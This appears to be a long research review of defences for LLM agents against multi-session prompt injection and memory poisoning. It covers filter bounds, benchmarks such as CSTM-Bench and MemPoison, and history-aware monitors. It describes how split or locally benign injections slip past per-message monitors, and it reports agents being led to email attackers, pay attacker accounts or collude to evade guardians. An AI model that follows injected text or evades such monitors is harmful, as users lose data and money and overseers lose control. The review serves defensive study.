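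The results also depend heavily on the attacker's effort. GPT-5.5 stored a false memory about the user in 4.2% of cases when Pulipaka and colleagues used a simple attack from earlier research, and in 99.8% when they used their own. In *MemoryDojo*, tuning the text raised Letta's task rate from 15.30% to 46.26% but Graphiti's only from 7.76% to 9.31%. Leong reports that Trojan Hippo, an attack that adapts to its target, reached 85–100% on two commercial models. Low rates from a weak attack are therefore poor evidence of safety. Strong attacks show what a capable attacker might achieve, which may be well above what the average attacker manages.

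Some models are more susceptible than others, but susceptibility doesn't line up neatly with age or ability. In Leong's tests, GPT-5 emailed the attacker in 1 of 10 runs, GPT-5.1 in all 10, and GPT-5.2 in 5 of 10. The software around a model can also change its result. GPT-5.5 stored nearly every false memory when Pulipaka and colleagues imitated OpenAI's way of presenting documents and memories, and fewer when they imitated Anthropic's or Google's. A company that builds its own agent on the same model may therefore get a quite different rate.

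These rates measure how often an attack succeeds once the attacker's text is in front of the agent or already in its memory. Nobody has good figures for how often an attacker's text reaches either place in practice, so the rates don't show how likely an ordinary user is to suffer an attack. They are useful for comparing memory systems or models within one study, where the attack and the definition of success stay the same.

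A mistake in the test can make an agent look resistant to attack. Leong's first screening of commercial models found no leaks in 210 runs, because the malicious document wasn't in the collection that the agents searched. A later version included the document, but a programming error discarded the attacker's rule when the agent tried to save it. In tests on the same day, GPT-5.1 emailed the attacker in 0 of 10 runs with the error and 10 of 10 with it fixed.

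## Can a filter that reads one message at a time catch these attacks?

A per-message filter can catch an attack only if at least one message, taken alone, differs from ordinary traffic. Many attacks include such a message. When an attack doesn't, a better per-message filter won't help, because no single message contains the evidence. Hu and Wang (2026) prove this in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* and work out how little such a filter can achieve.

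### The limit on any filter

Hu and Wang study systems in which several agents share a job. Each agent contributes a fragment of text, and the last agent assembles the fragments and runs the result. The attacker controls *k* of the fragments, and the filter scores each fragment separately. The same reasoning applies to a series of emails that a single agent reads.

They call an attack locally benign if every fragment is harmless as the filter sees it but the assembled object is harmful. Let *v*(*x*ᵢ) be what the filter sees of fragment *i*, let *C* be the procedure that assembles the fragments, and let *h* equal 1 for something harmful and 0 for something harmless. Then

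*h*(*v*(*x*ᵢ)) = 0 for every *i*, but *h*(*C*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₖ)) = 1

Even if every fragment of an attack is locally benign, a filter could learn that attackers' fragments tend to be odd in a particular way. The second condition therefore concerns how much attackers' messages differ statistically from ordinary ones. Total variation distance measures this difference as the largest gap between how often any feature, or combination of features, occurs in one kind of message and in the other. Suppose that 32% of attackers' emails and 30% of ordinary emails mention a deadline, and that the filter can detect no other difference between them. The total variation distance is then 0.02. A filter that flags every mention of a deadline catches 32% of the attacks but also flags 30% of the ordinary emails, which is only two percentage points better than flagging 30% of emails at random.

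Hu and Wang's bound says that this holds for every filter. If the total variation distance between attack fragments and ordinary ones is at most *ε*, the filter's true-positive rate (the share of attack fragments it flags) exceeds its false-positive rate by at most *ε*. For the proof, let *P*(*o*) and *Q*(*o*) be the probabilities that the filter observes *o* when the fragment comes from an attack and from ordinary traffic, and let *φ*(*o*) be the probability that it then raises a flag. Summing over all possible observations gives

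TPR − FPR = Σ *φ*(*o*) [*P*(*o*) − *Q*(*o*)] ≤ Σ₊ [*P*(*o*) − *Q*(*o*)] = TV(*P*, *Q*) ≤ *ε*

where Σ₊ includes only the observations that are more common in attacks. The first inequality holds because *φ* lies between 0 and 1, so the filter does best by always flagging those observations and never flagging the others.

The proof doesn't depend on how the filter works, so neither a larger model nor several filters voting on the same fragment can beat the bound. Ray (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *What Can Be Enforced?* using the statistics of hypothesis testing. For any given rate of missed attacks, no rule can reduce the rate of wrongly blocked actions below a certain minimum without more information.

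With *ε* = 0.02 and a false-positive rate of 5%, a filter can detect at most 7% of attack fragments. If an attack has three fragments, the flags are independent, and the system raises an alarm whenever the filter flags any fragment, it will detect at most 1 − 0.93³ ≈ 19.6% of attacks and wrongly stop 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3% of harmless sets of three. Most of the increase in detection is matched by an increase in false alarms. If the developer adjusts the filter to flag fewer messages, so that only 5% of harmless sets cause an alarm, it can detect at most about 10.7% of attacks.

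| How the system uses the filter | False alarms | Attacks detected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| On one fragment | 5% | 7% |
| Alarm if it flags any of three fragments | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, adjusted to keep false alarms at 5% | 5% | 10.7% |

Longer sessions make false alarms more likely. At a false-positive rate of 5% per message, a harmless session of 100 messages has a 99.4% chance of at least one.

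The bound doesn't apply to a check that scores the fragments jointly. Suppose two messages each name either Monday or Friday. In ordinary traffic the two choices are independent, and in attacks they always match. Each message names Monday half the time in both cases, so a per-message filter can't distinguish attacks from ordinary traffic. A check that flags every matching pair catches all the attacks, but it also flags half of the harmless pairs.

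The bound can apply even to delayed attacks that have only one part. If the false note about Harbor Clearing looks much like honest bookkeeping notes to the filter, the filter can't reliably pick it out.

### What the experiments found

Hu and Wang report most of their results as AUROC, the probability that a filter gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. A perfect filter has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

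The paper's best test of a per-message filter uses AgentDojo, which comes with a trained detector for prompt injection. When the injections were simply split into pieces, the detector still had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84. Under the paper's formula, an AUROC of 0.82 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.4, so these fragments were easy to tell from ordinary tool results. When each fragment was made to look benign on its own, the AUROC fell to about 0.50, which is chance level.

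Joining the locally benign fragments end to end didn't help the detector, whose AUROC stayed at about 0.50. A different check scored whether the fragments could be grouped and ordered into a single object, and it separated attacks from harmless cases perfectly. The evidence was therefore in how the fragments fitted together. Hu and Wang present these checks as ways to find out where the evidence is, not as products.

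Hu and Wang also ran complete attacks on four open models, with 50 attempts per model. Without a filter, between 58% and 100% of the locally benign attacks succeeded, and a per-message filter with a 5% false-positive rate left those figures unchanged. A gate that recovered the assembled program before it ran blocked every attack, but they had given the gate the attacker's method for disguising the fragments. A real defender would have to work out that method, and a monitor with the full log may still fail to do so.

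The main experiments test attacks that split harmful program code into three fragments within one session. They provide little evidence about an attack that plants three misleading facts over a month.

A more basic gap between the proof and the tests is that Hu and Wang never measured the total variation distance. An AUROC of 0.50 shows only that one filter failed, and their appendices include two cases in which another filter would have succeeded. In one, a statistical filter scored between 0.475 and 0.504, while a simple check for pieces of code scored 1.000 on the same fragments. In the other, a per-message filter scored 0.000 on attacks with two, three or five fragments. This means the filter rated every attack less suspicious than every harmless case, so reversing its scores would have separated them perfectly. With ten fragments, the same filter caught 90% of the attacks without its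 scores being reversed.

The bound is sound, but only experiments can show whether a given attack comes close to it. The AgentDojo result is the more convincing evidence that some attacks come close, because the detector had caught the plainly split versions.

### Real attackers often leave traces

Many attackers make little effort to blend in. The security company Forcepoint searched its own traffic data for a few stock phrases, such as ones telling a model to disregard its instructions. Its *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes injections it found this way on live web pages. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive with monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages each, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that both companies found real examples. A per-message filter could catch pages like those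 in Forcepoint's collection, just as Microsoft's keyword searches found the promotional prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons.

Attacks that reuse text are also easier to filter. If an attacker sends the same unusual paragraph to thousands of people, the total variation distance between those messages and ordinary email is close to 1, and a filter that checks for the paragraph can catch every copy.

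These searches can't show what share of attacks a filter would catch, because a search for stock phrases finds only the attacks that contain them. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. An attacker with a specific target would also be more likely to send an email than to publish a web page.

Filters usually look for text that reads like a command, but some attacks contain no such text. For example, the forged records that Choi and colleagues tested all got past an input filter. Recognizing that such a record is false may require facts that the filter doesn't have.

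Benchmark scores can also make a filter look better than it is. Hu and Wang tested R-Judge, a collection of agent records labelled safe or unsafe, with a classifier that used only each record's length. This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.940, almost as good as one that used the content. When they matched the lengths of safe and unsafe records, a detector that relied on length did no better than chance. A high score on such a benchmark may reflect how its makers wrote the examples, and an attacker has no reason to write the same way.

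### Records that do harm only together

If an agent has memory, a filter can also check each record when the agent saves it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested filters at this point using ten models and 1,227 cases of three kinds. Some attacks plant one openly harmful record, such as a false address for a company's production system. Others plant several plausible records. In one example, the attacker plants a record that the company has two deployment environments, another that the new one is faster, and a third with the new one's address, which belongs to the attacker. The rest plant a single record that has no effect until a particular task comes up, such as preparing a monthly report.

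The figures below show how often the agent's later response matched what the attacker wanted. The combined defence checks records before storage, filters out unusual ones and adjusts which records the agent retrieves.

| Attack | No defence | Consistency check before storage | Model judges each record before storage | Combined defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful record | 45.4% | 4.8% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
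| Several records that do harm together | 51.7% | 22.5% | 22.4% | 11.6% |
| One dormant record | 76.7% | 27.8% | 19.2% | 14.2% |

The consistency check prevented about 89% of the successful attacks that used one harmful record, but only 56% of those that used several records and 64% of those that used a dormant one. Gao and colleagues call this a structural blind spot, which fairly describes the cause, since a filter can't detect a combination that doesn't exist yet. But the check stopped more than half of the composed attacks, so their parts must have been distinguishable from ordinary records. In the deployment example, the third record contains the attacker's address, and a filter with a list of the company's real addresses could flag it without reading the other two.

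The consistency check had little effect on the agents' accuracy when there was no attack. They answered correctly 94.4% of the time with no defence and 93.7% with the check. These figures don't measure how often the check wrongly flagged harmless stored records, because an agent can lose a harmless record and still answer the next question correctly.

Composed attacks can also fail because the agent has to retrieve all the parts at once. With filters screening the records before storage, 38.6% of the composed attacks got their parts into memory but failed because the agent never retrieved the full set. When it did, 83.6% of the cases ended in harm. When Gao and colleagues removed the planted records from what the agent had retrieved and reran the task, 88.9% of the harmful responses became correct, which is good evidence that the records caused the harm.

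By contrast, one defence that acts at retrieval worked better against composed attacks than against attacks with one harmful record. It favours records from more reliable sources when the agent searches its memory. This cut the success rate of composed attacks from 51.7% to 17.0%, but that of single-record attacks only from 45.4% to 43.7%, probably because a composed attack fails if the search drops any one of its parts.

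### Judging the final action

An attack that steals money or data has to end in an action, such as a payment or an email. A filter placed just before the tool runs can check that full action, however many harmless-looking steps came before it. The filter would miss harm that doesn't involve a tool call, such as bad advice an agent gives because of a false memory.

Whether the filter can judge an action depends on where the evidence is. *ToolRosetta* (2026) contrasts two benchmarks. In AgentHarm, the user asks for something harmful and the tool call is itself the harm, so the filter may be able to identify it from the call alone. In AgentDojo, the evidence is in the injected instruction that the agent read earlier.

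*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives two banking examples from AgentDojo. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the first, the money goes to a supplier who has sent an invoice and appears in the transaction history. In the second, it goes to an account that appears only in an attacker's email. A filter that reads only the last call has an amount and an account number, which don't show whether the payment is legitimate.

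To measure how much a filter can still achieve, Kekatos and colleagues applied five rules to recorded runs. The rules flag risky types of action, such as deleting data, sending money or sending information out, unless someone approved them earlier. Recordings from the AgentDojo benchmark contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky action in them. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks and 29.3% of the harmless runs. They also flagged the final harmful step in 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, a collection of attacks made of ordinary-looking tool calls.

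The final action therefore often looks risky. But people give agents access to email and bank accounts so that the agents can send messages and make payments. In the banking tasks, a rule that flagged every payment caught 79.2% of the successful attacks but also flagged 44.0% of the harmless runs. When Kekatos and colleagues limited the rule to payees who had not appeared in earlier account data, detection fell to 70.0% and false alarms fell to 24.0%. These false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, of which the first rule flagged 11 and the limited rule flagged 6. Across 700 harmless banking runs by various models, the same limit removed 75 false alarms and added none.

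A filter can judge an action without its history in two situations. In the first, the action is unacceptable whatever came before, such as emailing the user's saved passwords to a stranger. In the second, the filter can check the action against a record that someone else keeps. For example, if the bank keeps a list of approved payees, the filter can look up the account without knowing how the agent chose it. The list would stop the payment to the attacker, but it would also stop the first payment to every new supplier. To tell these payments apart, the filter would need to know what the user had asked for or where the account number came from.

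### Rules that need memory

Computer scientists studied this problem long before language-model agents existed. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider showed that a monitor that watches a program's steps and stops the program before a violation can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule that any bad run breaks at a definite step, after which nothing the program does can undo the violation.

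One of his examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. A monitor for this rule needs only two states, because it only has to remember whether the program has read a file. It starts in the first state, where the program may do anything. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the second state, where it blocks any attempt to send.

A per-message filter has only one state, so it has to treat sending the same way whether or not the program has read a file. It can enforce the rule only by forbidding all sending or all file reading, which also blocks acceptable behaviour. Otherwise, it allows the sequence that the rule prohibits. The same problem arises in the first example of a composed attack, where the leaked appointments come from a calendar instead of a file.

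The necessary memory is often small. Schneider expected the rules that matter in practice to need only modest storage, and Ray's examples for an email and payments assistant fit that view. A daily limit on payments to each recipient needs a running total, and a rule against sending anything after the user withdraws permission needs one yes-or-no fact. Ray's third rule, which forbids emailing personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list, needs no history. But someone or something has to judge whether the text contains personal data, and a model can make mistakes in that judgment that more memory wouldn't correct.

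In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that shares calendar information for a user who has agreed to limited disclosure. Each message is acceptable alone, but together they can exceed the limit. Without a guard, an agent using the open model Qwen3-30B exceeded it in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the agent's stated purpose made almost no difference, and the agent still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that added up what the agent had already disclosed kept it within the limit in every run and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. The other model tested, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

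Developers are now building this kind of memory into tools for agents. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that enforces rules about the order of tool calls. *Tether* (2026) can enforce a ban on network access after an agent reads a sensitive file, which is close to Schneider's original example. Schneider also raised the difficulty of recognising every way of sending a message. An agent might run a script that contacts a server without calling an email tool, so Tether monitors what the agent's actions do to the system as well as its commands.

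The memory also has to be trustworthy. In the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues found that a single planted line could make the attacker's account look like a known payee in 94% of the runs their rule would otherwise have flagged. They fixed this by accepting a payee as known only if the name came from a lookup the agent itself had made. The rule then caught as many attacks as before, with no extra false alarms. It would still fail if the attacker had corrupted the source the agent looked up.

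Even a monitor that remembers everything in a session can't enforce some rules. Schneider's example is information flow, or whether a secret influenced what a program revealed. That depends partly on what the program would have revealed if the secret had been different, which a record of a single run doesn't show.

Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may tell outsiders when the user is free but must not let its answer depend on why the user is busy. In one run, the busy period is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10; in another, it is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are free in both runs, so neither offer is wrong by itself. When nine models judged the actions one at a time, eight blocked nothing in 30 trials and the ninth blocked an action in three. In every trial, all nine blocked an obvious leak in which the agent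 forwarded data to an outsider. When the same models saw both runs side by side, eight detected the problem every time, and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17 of 30 trials.

Pandey and colleagues constructed this pair of runs to show the gap. They found no such leak in 80 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the scheduling assistant. A cautious developer could still prevent the leak by having an ordinary monitor block anything the assistant tries to send after it has seen why the user is busy. But then an assistant that had opened the full calendar could not propose a meeting.

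## Does reading the whole history solve the problem?

In the most direct test so far, a model that read the full history caught no more attacks than the same model reading one session at a time. Hu and Wang's limit on per-message filters doesn't apply to a monitor that reads many messages together, such as a capable model asked whether anything in the whole history is wrong. But the model still has to detect the evidence in that history.

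### A test with three readers

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) built this test, CSTM-Bench, from 54 synthetic scenarios. Each scenario gives an agent a job, such as customer support or managing software deployments, and a short policy on what it must not do. In 26 scenarios, a series of messages adds up to an attack that breaks the policy. Another 14 are plainly benign. The last 14 are benign but resemble an attack when read across sessions. In some of these, a long run of routine approvals ends with a request to approve one more thing. In the others, parallel agents each receive half of an instruction.

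Each attack scenario contains 22 to 40 sessions, and each session is little more than a single long message. On average, about four of the messages in a scenario belong to the attack.

In the original version of CSTM-Bench, every attack includes at least one session that a model can recognise as a violation without seeing the others. In the reworded version, many attacks have no such session, while the benign scenarios are unchanged. The paper gives both 12 and 14 as the number of attacks fully reworded in this way. Twelve fits the results, since the single-session reader still catches 14 of the 26 attacks, which leaves 12.

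Azarafrooz compared three readers, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The single-session reader judges each session separately and flags the scenario if any session looks like a violation. The full-log reader reads all the incoming messages in date order and gives one verdict. The buffer reader reads up to 50 messages. A statistical model scores how far each message departs from examples that comply with the agent's policy, and the buffer keeps those that score above a threshold, with the most unusual first.

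| Reader | Attacks caught, original version | Attacks caught, reworded version | False alarms, plainly benign | False alarms, confusingly benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single session | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Buffer of 50 | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The full-log reader did have one advantage over the single-session reader. It raised false alarms on 7 of the 28 benign scenarios, compared with 12 for the single-session reader. The buffer reader raised the fewest false alarms and caught the most attacks in the reworded version.

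The paper's combined score misleadingly ranks the full log above the buffer in both versions. Nearly a third of the score is awarded for keeping the buffer stable between checks, which saves computation. The full-log reader automatically gets full marks for this because it has no buffer. Azarafrooz acknowledges that the two readers' combined scores are not comparable.

### Why the full log did no better

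The longest log filled 14.8% of the model's context window, so the model received every message in full and lack of space was not the reason.

The totals for the reworded version also don't show how often the two readers disagreed. The single-session and full-log readers both caught eight of the attacks, and both missed seven. The full-log reader caught five that the single-session reader missed, including one in which an attacker gathered credentials in stages. One would hope for such gains from reading sessions together, but the full-log reader also missed six attacks that the single-session reader caught. In each of those six, the log included the session that the same model had flagged when reading it alone.

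Azarafrooz attributes the six misses to dilution, meaning that most of the log looks like authorised, routine work and a few odd messages are not enough to change the model's overall verdict. This is plausible, but the single-session reader also gets many more chances to raise an alarm. It judges about 24 sessions in a typical attack scenario and has to flag only one, while the full-log reader gives a single verdict. The benign scenarios have about 17 sessions each. If the single-session reader wrongly flagged 3% of harmless sessions, independently of one another, it would raise a false alarm in 1 − 0.97¹⁷ ≈ 40% of these scenarios, close to the 43% observed. Some of the six extra catches may therefore come from its greater tendency to raise alarms rather than from the shorter text it reads. A fairer comparison would adjust both readers to the same false-alarm rate, which is hard to do when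 each answers only yes or no.

The readers also share weaknesses because they use the same model on the same kind of text. Wording that leads one to judge an attack harmless is likely to have the same effect on the other. More generally, an attacker's text can mislead a monitor that reads it.

### How strong is the case for the buffer?

With only 26 attacks, the results are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 32% to 68% for the full-log reader's 13 of 26 and about 54% to 86% for the buffer reader's 19 of 26. The intervals for the false-alarm rates on the confusing scenarios are even wider, at roughly 27% to 73% for the full log and 8% to 48% for the buffer.

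Because both readers judged the same attacks, comparing them case by case is more informative. In the reworded version, the buffer reader caught seven attacks that the full-log reader missed, and missed one that the full-log reader caught. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The buffer is probably better on these scenarios, but the result falls slightly short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

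It is also unclear why the buffer helped. Its 50-message limit can't be the reason in the attack scenarios, because none has more than 40 messages. The benefit could have come from leaving out ordinary messages, putting the most unusual ones first, or the instructions to the model, which Azarafrooz changed to suit the buffer. The paper lists the effect of those instructions as an open question. Giving the full-log reader the same messages in the buffer's order would be an easy first step toward an answer.

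Azarafrooz is the sole author and works for Intrinsec AI, which publishes a plugin with a similar selection method. The readers and the model that reworded the attacks all come from Anthropic, and nobody tuned the readers' prompts. A better prompt might help the full-log reader more than the buffer reader. Azarafrooz acknowledges most of this and advises treating every figure as directional.

The test also provides little evidence about whether an alarm would come in time. The full-log reader gives its verdict after the last message, but the scoring then counts every message in the attack as detected. The recall figures therefore show whether a reader recognised the attack at all, whereas a real monitor would have to recognise it before the payment or the leak.

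### Newer tests

In *Magnet*, the closest thing to a replication, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested 336 scenarios with a model from a different company, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their attacker is the dishonest customer. A detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks, while one modelled on Azarafrooz's buffer, which kept the 20 most suspicious messages, caught 72.0%. The buffer also caught more attacks than judging the sessions separately in the reworded version of CSTM-Bench (19 against 14), but it caught one fewer in the original version.

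Their third detector, Magnet, caught 75.0%. It relies on a list in which experts have divided each kind of attack into components. After session *j*, a model reads what the agent produced and fills in a row of ones and zeros, *v*ⱼ, to show which components the agent supplied. The customer's running record is

*V* = *v*₁ ∨ *v*₂ ∨ … ∨ *v*ₙ

where ∨ means "or", so a component stays on the record once any session has supplied it. The detector raises an alarm when the record contains enough components of one kind of attack. Harmless sessions can't remove anything from the record, which should protect it from dilution.

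The list covers only attacks that the experts anticipated, and the scenarios covered only two kinds of harm. The advantage over the buffer is also small. Three percentage points is about five attacks if half the scenarios were attacks, as the paper's description of a balanced set suggests.

Isak and Dressman also added more and more benign sessions to the attack scenarios and found that this made little difference to any of their detectors. That is some evidence against dilution as a general problem, but they didn't test a model that reads the full log, where dilution should matter most.

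*The Oversight Gap* (2026) separates diluted evidence from missing evidence. It tested seven models as monitors on histories of 2 to 64 turns. In one condition, the monitor saw a single history that contained no evidence of the violation, and accuracy stayed at chance level, between 49.6% and 50.3%, at every length. In the other, the monitor saw the rule to apply and the two histories that reveal the violation when compared. Two models fell from near-perfect accuracy on short histories to barely better than chance on long ones, and their results on short histories did not predict the drop. The other five did not show this drop. Dilution is therefore a problem for some models, but CSTM-Bench tested only one model, so it can't show how common the problem is.

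Long histories can also make harmless work look suspicious. *Paranoid Monitors* tested monitors on lengthened records of a bank-transfer task. Beyond 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), standard monitors gave harmless records higher suspicion scores than malicious ones. Performance recovered when the monitor first extracted the relevant facts into a ledger and then judged only the ledger. As with the buffer, the model makes its final judgement on a shorter text.

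*StepShield* (2026) supports the same conclusion, but much more weakly. A model that saw only the agent's current step caught 58% of the violations. It caught 62% when it also saw the five preceding steps, and 60% when it saw all of them. The longest histories had 20 steps, so these results are weak evidence about months of email. Reading everything mainly made the checks slower, at 850 milliseconds each instead of 510.

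History helps most when the monitor is designed to look for specific things. In *NEXUS* (2026), a rule-based monitor that judged each turn separately caught none of 95 unsafe sessions. It caught all 95 once it kept a record of the data the agent had exposed, the permissions it had gained, the number of unsafe attempts and the session's cost. It raised no false alarms in 25 legitimate sessions, but with so few sessions the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 13%. The researchers wrote the test sessions themselves, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the rules work when the monitor has the necessary information.

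It is harder to say how many attacks can be detected only by reading the history. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari, 2026) labelled every step in 12,536 synthetic records of agents at work and trained a simple classifier on surface features. The classifier caught 55.4% of all attacks but only 23.1% of those that took effect after a delay. Pinjari concludes that detecting nearly half of the attacks requires a model of the whole sequence. The low rate for delayed attacks fits that view, but a more capable classifier might catch many of the missed attacks while still examining only single steps.

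### Is intent best read from the prompts?

Azarafrooz also gives a theoretical reason for monitoring incoming prompts instead of logs of what the agent did. Let *G* be the attacker's goal, *P* the prompt, *E* what the agent and its tools then do, and *L* the resulting log. The argument assumes that each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it:

*G* → *P* → *E* → *L*

A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, then gives

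*I*(*G*; *P*) ≥ *I*(*G*; *E*) ≥ *I*(*G*; *L*)

Here *I*(*G*; *P*) is the mutual information between the goal and the prompt, which is the average amount by which reading the prompt reduces an ideal reader's uncertainty about the goal. Each step in the chain can lose information about the goal but cannot add any. On this view, a monitor should read the prompts because nothing later in the chain can reveal more about what the attacker wants.

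The theorem is sound, but the chain fits only an attacker who writes the prompts, such as the dishonest customer. An outsider's goal enters through an email, a web page or a document, *W*, which the agent reads with a tool:

*G* → *W* → *E* → *L*

The user's prompt isn't in this chain. If it is independent of the attacker's goal, then *I*(*G*; *P*) = 0, and the prompt alone reveals nothing about that goal. Suppose the attacker is equally likely to want a payment sent to either of two accounts. The user asks the agent to pay this month's bills in both cases, so the prompt carries no information about which account the attacker chose. The attacker's email contains the account number, so it carries one bit.

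Leong's forwarding test has this structure, because the false rule came from a retrieved document. A monitor that read every prompt in all four sessions would have found no wrongdoing by the user.

The argument can be fixed by counting everything the model reads, including tool results, as incoming text. It then supports inspecting outside content as early as possible, which is sensible. But CSTM-Bench doesn't test this version, because all its attack messages are written as user messages, even in the scenarios modelled on poisoned memory.

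Early inspection doesn't guarantee detection either. Xie and colleagues ran four open-source filters on their cross-session attacks. The filters flagged between 0% and 14.8% of cases when the planted content first arrived, and between 0.4% and 36.2% when it reappeared in the later session.

Even for a dishonest customer, the inequality doesn't show that prompts are better than a log that includes them. Reading both can't reduce the information available, since *I*(*G*; *P*, *L*) ≥ *I*(*G*; *P*). The theorem also concerns an ideal reader, which real models are not. In CSTM-Bench, the buffer is a selection from the log, so it can't contain more information about the attacker's goal. An ideal reader would therefore do at least as well with the log, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with the buffer.

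Isak and Dressman recommend nearly the opposite of Azarafrooz's advice. They would monitor what the agent produces, because a customer can easily give an innocent reason for a request. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because it is about the attacker's goal, while a provider may care more about whether the agent has supplied something harmful. If the agent refused, for example, the prompt may still reveal a bad goal, but only the reply shows that no harm resulted.

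A monitor can also read all of these sources as the session unfolds. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, describe one that keeps its own security notes, separate from the agent's memory. The notes change at each turn *t* according to

*m*ₜ = *M*(*m*ₜ₋₁, *s*ₜ₋₁)

where *s*ₜ₋₁ contains the agent's last action, what the tool returned and anything the user added. A second component, the judge, then approves or blocks the next action on the basis of *m*ₜ. The judge never has to reread the whole history, which avoids the quadratic growth in cost.

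The researchers tested malicious users and outsiders separately. When the outsider controlled only what the tools returned, the monitor reduced the attack success rate to 0%, and the agent still completed 73.0% of its ordinary tasks, about as many as without a defence. When the user was the attacker, the success rate fell from 100% to 8.3%. These results show that a monitor can find useful evidence outside the user's prompts. However, the researchers excluded poisoned memory from the tests, and the notes share a weakness with an agent's own memory, since the model has to select what to keep before it is clear what will matter.

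### What the history leaves out

One agent's complete history may contain only part of an attack. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared a monitor that judged each action separately with a guardian that remembered earlier ones. In a coding task with one compromised agent, these defences cut the attack success rate by 60 percentage points. When agents colluded, neither defence gave measurable protection. Catching collusion may require a monitor that reads several agents' histories together.

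Logs can also omit the step that connects an old memory to a new action. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) studied what a monitor can learn from a log of the agent's tool calls. When the agent had to call a tool to get the planted content from memory, the logs of all 289 successful attacks in the main controlled tests showed a retrieval followed by an outgoing message or shared document. When the surrounding software put the content into the prompt automatically, attacks still succeeded, but the log contained no such retrieval. Hermes loads its memory automatically, so it appears to have the same gap.

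Developers can close the gap by recording automatic retrievals too, which standard logging tools already support. The monitor would still have to distinguish attacks from ordinary work, because agents often look something up before they send an email. In Leong's tests, an alarm based on that sequence went off in 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless runs. If 1% of runs were attacks, fewer than 4% of the alarms would be real. Checking whether the recipient was outside the organisation didn't solve this. That check alone flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside business contacts, and the two checks together still flagged 45%.

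## What would a monitor of many sessions need in order to work in practice?

In the earlier example, the agent saves a false email about invoices as a note and acts on it weeks later. To stop the agent from sending an invoice to the attacker, a monitor has to link the invoice to the note and the note to the email. This requires records of what the agent's tools returned and what the agent wrote to memory, kept in storage that outlasts both sessions. The monitor has to reach a verdict before the agent sends the invoice, without holding up thousands of legitimate invoices. Its operator has to be able to afford to run it on every session and needs a lawful basis for keeping other people's email for weeks. Several published systems meet some of these seven requirements, but none of those described below has met all seven in a test.

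### Linking the email to the invoice

A monitor needs to link the session that wrote a piece of text to the later session that read it. Grouping sessions by account is easy but too coarse, because a busy account may have hundreds of sessions, nearly all of them irrelevant. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that neither session is enough to reveal the attack on its own, because planting the text looks like a normal write to memory and using it looks like a normal read. The survey concludes that defenders have to audit memory across sessions.

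*AgentLoupe* (2026) makes this link inside the operating system. When an agent writes a file, AgentLoupe labels the file with the chain of activity that produced it, then recovers the label when another session opens the file. In a case study, one session wrote a malicious instruction into a project's instruction file, and a separate session later carried it out in response to an ordinary request. The label connected the two sessions. An earlier tool, AgentSight, could record both sessions but not connect them, because it only links events that are in the same process family or happen close together in time.

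This was a single demonstration with 126 log entries, so it doesn't show how well the method would work when hundreds of sessions read the same file. Text copied from a labeled file into a calendar or a database that another company runs also loses its label, unless that company's software preserves it.

The records have to cover more than the agent's own tool calls. As Leong's experiments showed, a log of those calls omits any memory the surrounding software loads into the prompt automatically. For the invoice, the monitor would need the text of the email, the sender's address from the mail service, the note the agent saved, and the fact that the note was in the prompt when the agent sent the invoice.

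A monitor may not need to store much between events. In one of the test sessions in *NEXUS*, the agent comes across a sensitive item and makes a plain network request two turns later. The monitor flags the request only because it has kept the item on a list. In another session, the agent makes three unsafe attempts and then tries to read a sensitive file. The monitor would otherwise allow the read, but it has counted the earlier attempts, so it asks for confirmation. The list and the count each cover a single session. To catch a delayed attack, the operator would have to save the list when the session ends and decide how long to keep each entry.

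### In time to stop the harm

*Kairos* (2026) bases its design on the observation that a monitor only has to act before an effect becomes irreversible, not at the moment the agent proposes an action. The monitor can therefore hold an effect back and release it later. For instance, an agent's edit to a file can wait in a temporary copy while a slower check runs.

Delaying an action for review helps most when people already expect the action to take time. Few users would notice if a payment to a new supplier went out ten minutes late, and ten minutes is long enough to check thoroughly where the account number came from. A delay is harder to accept when the agent needs the result for its next step, such as a reply from a web service.

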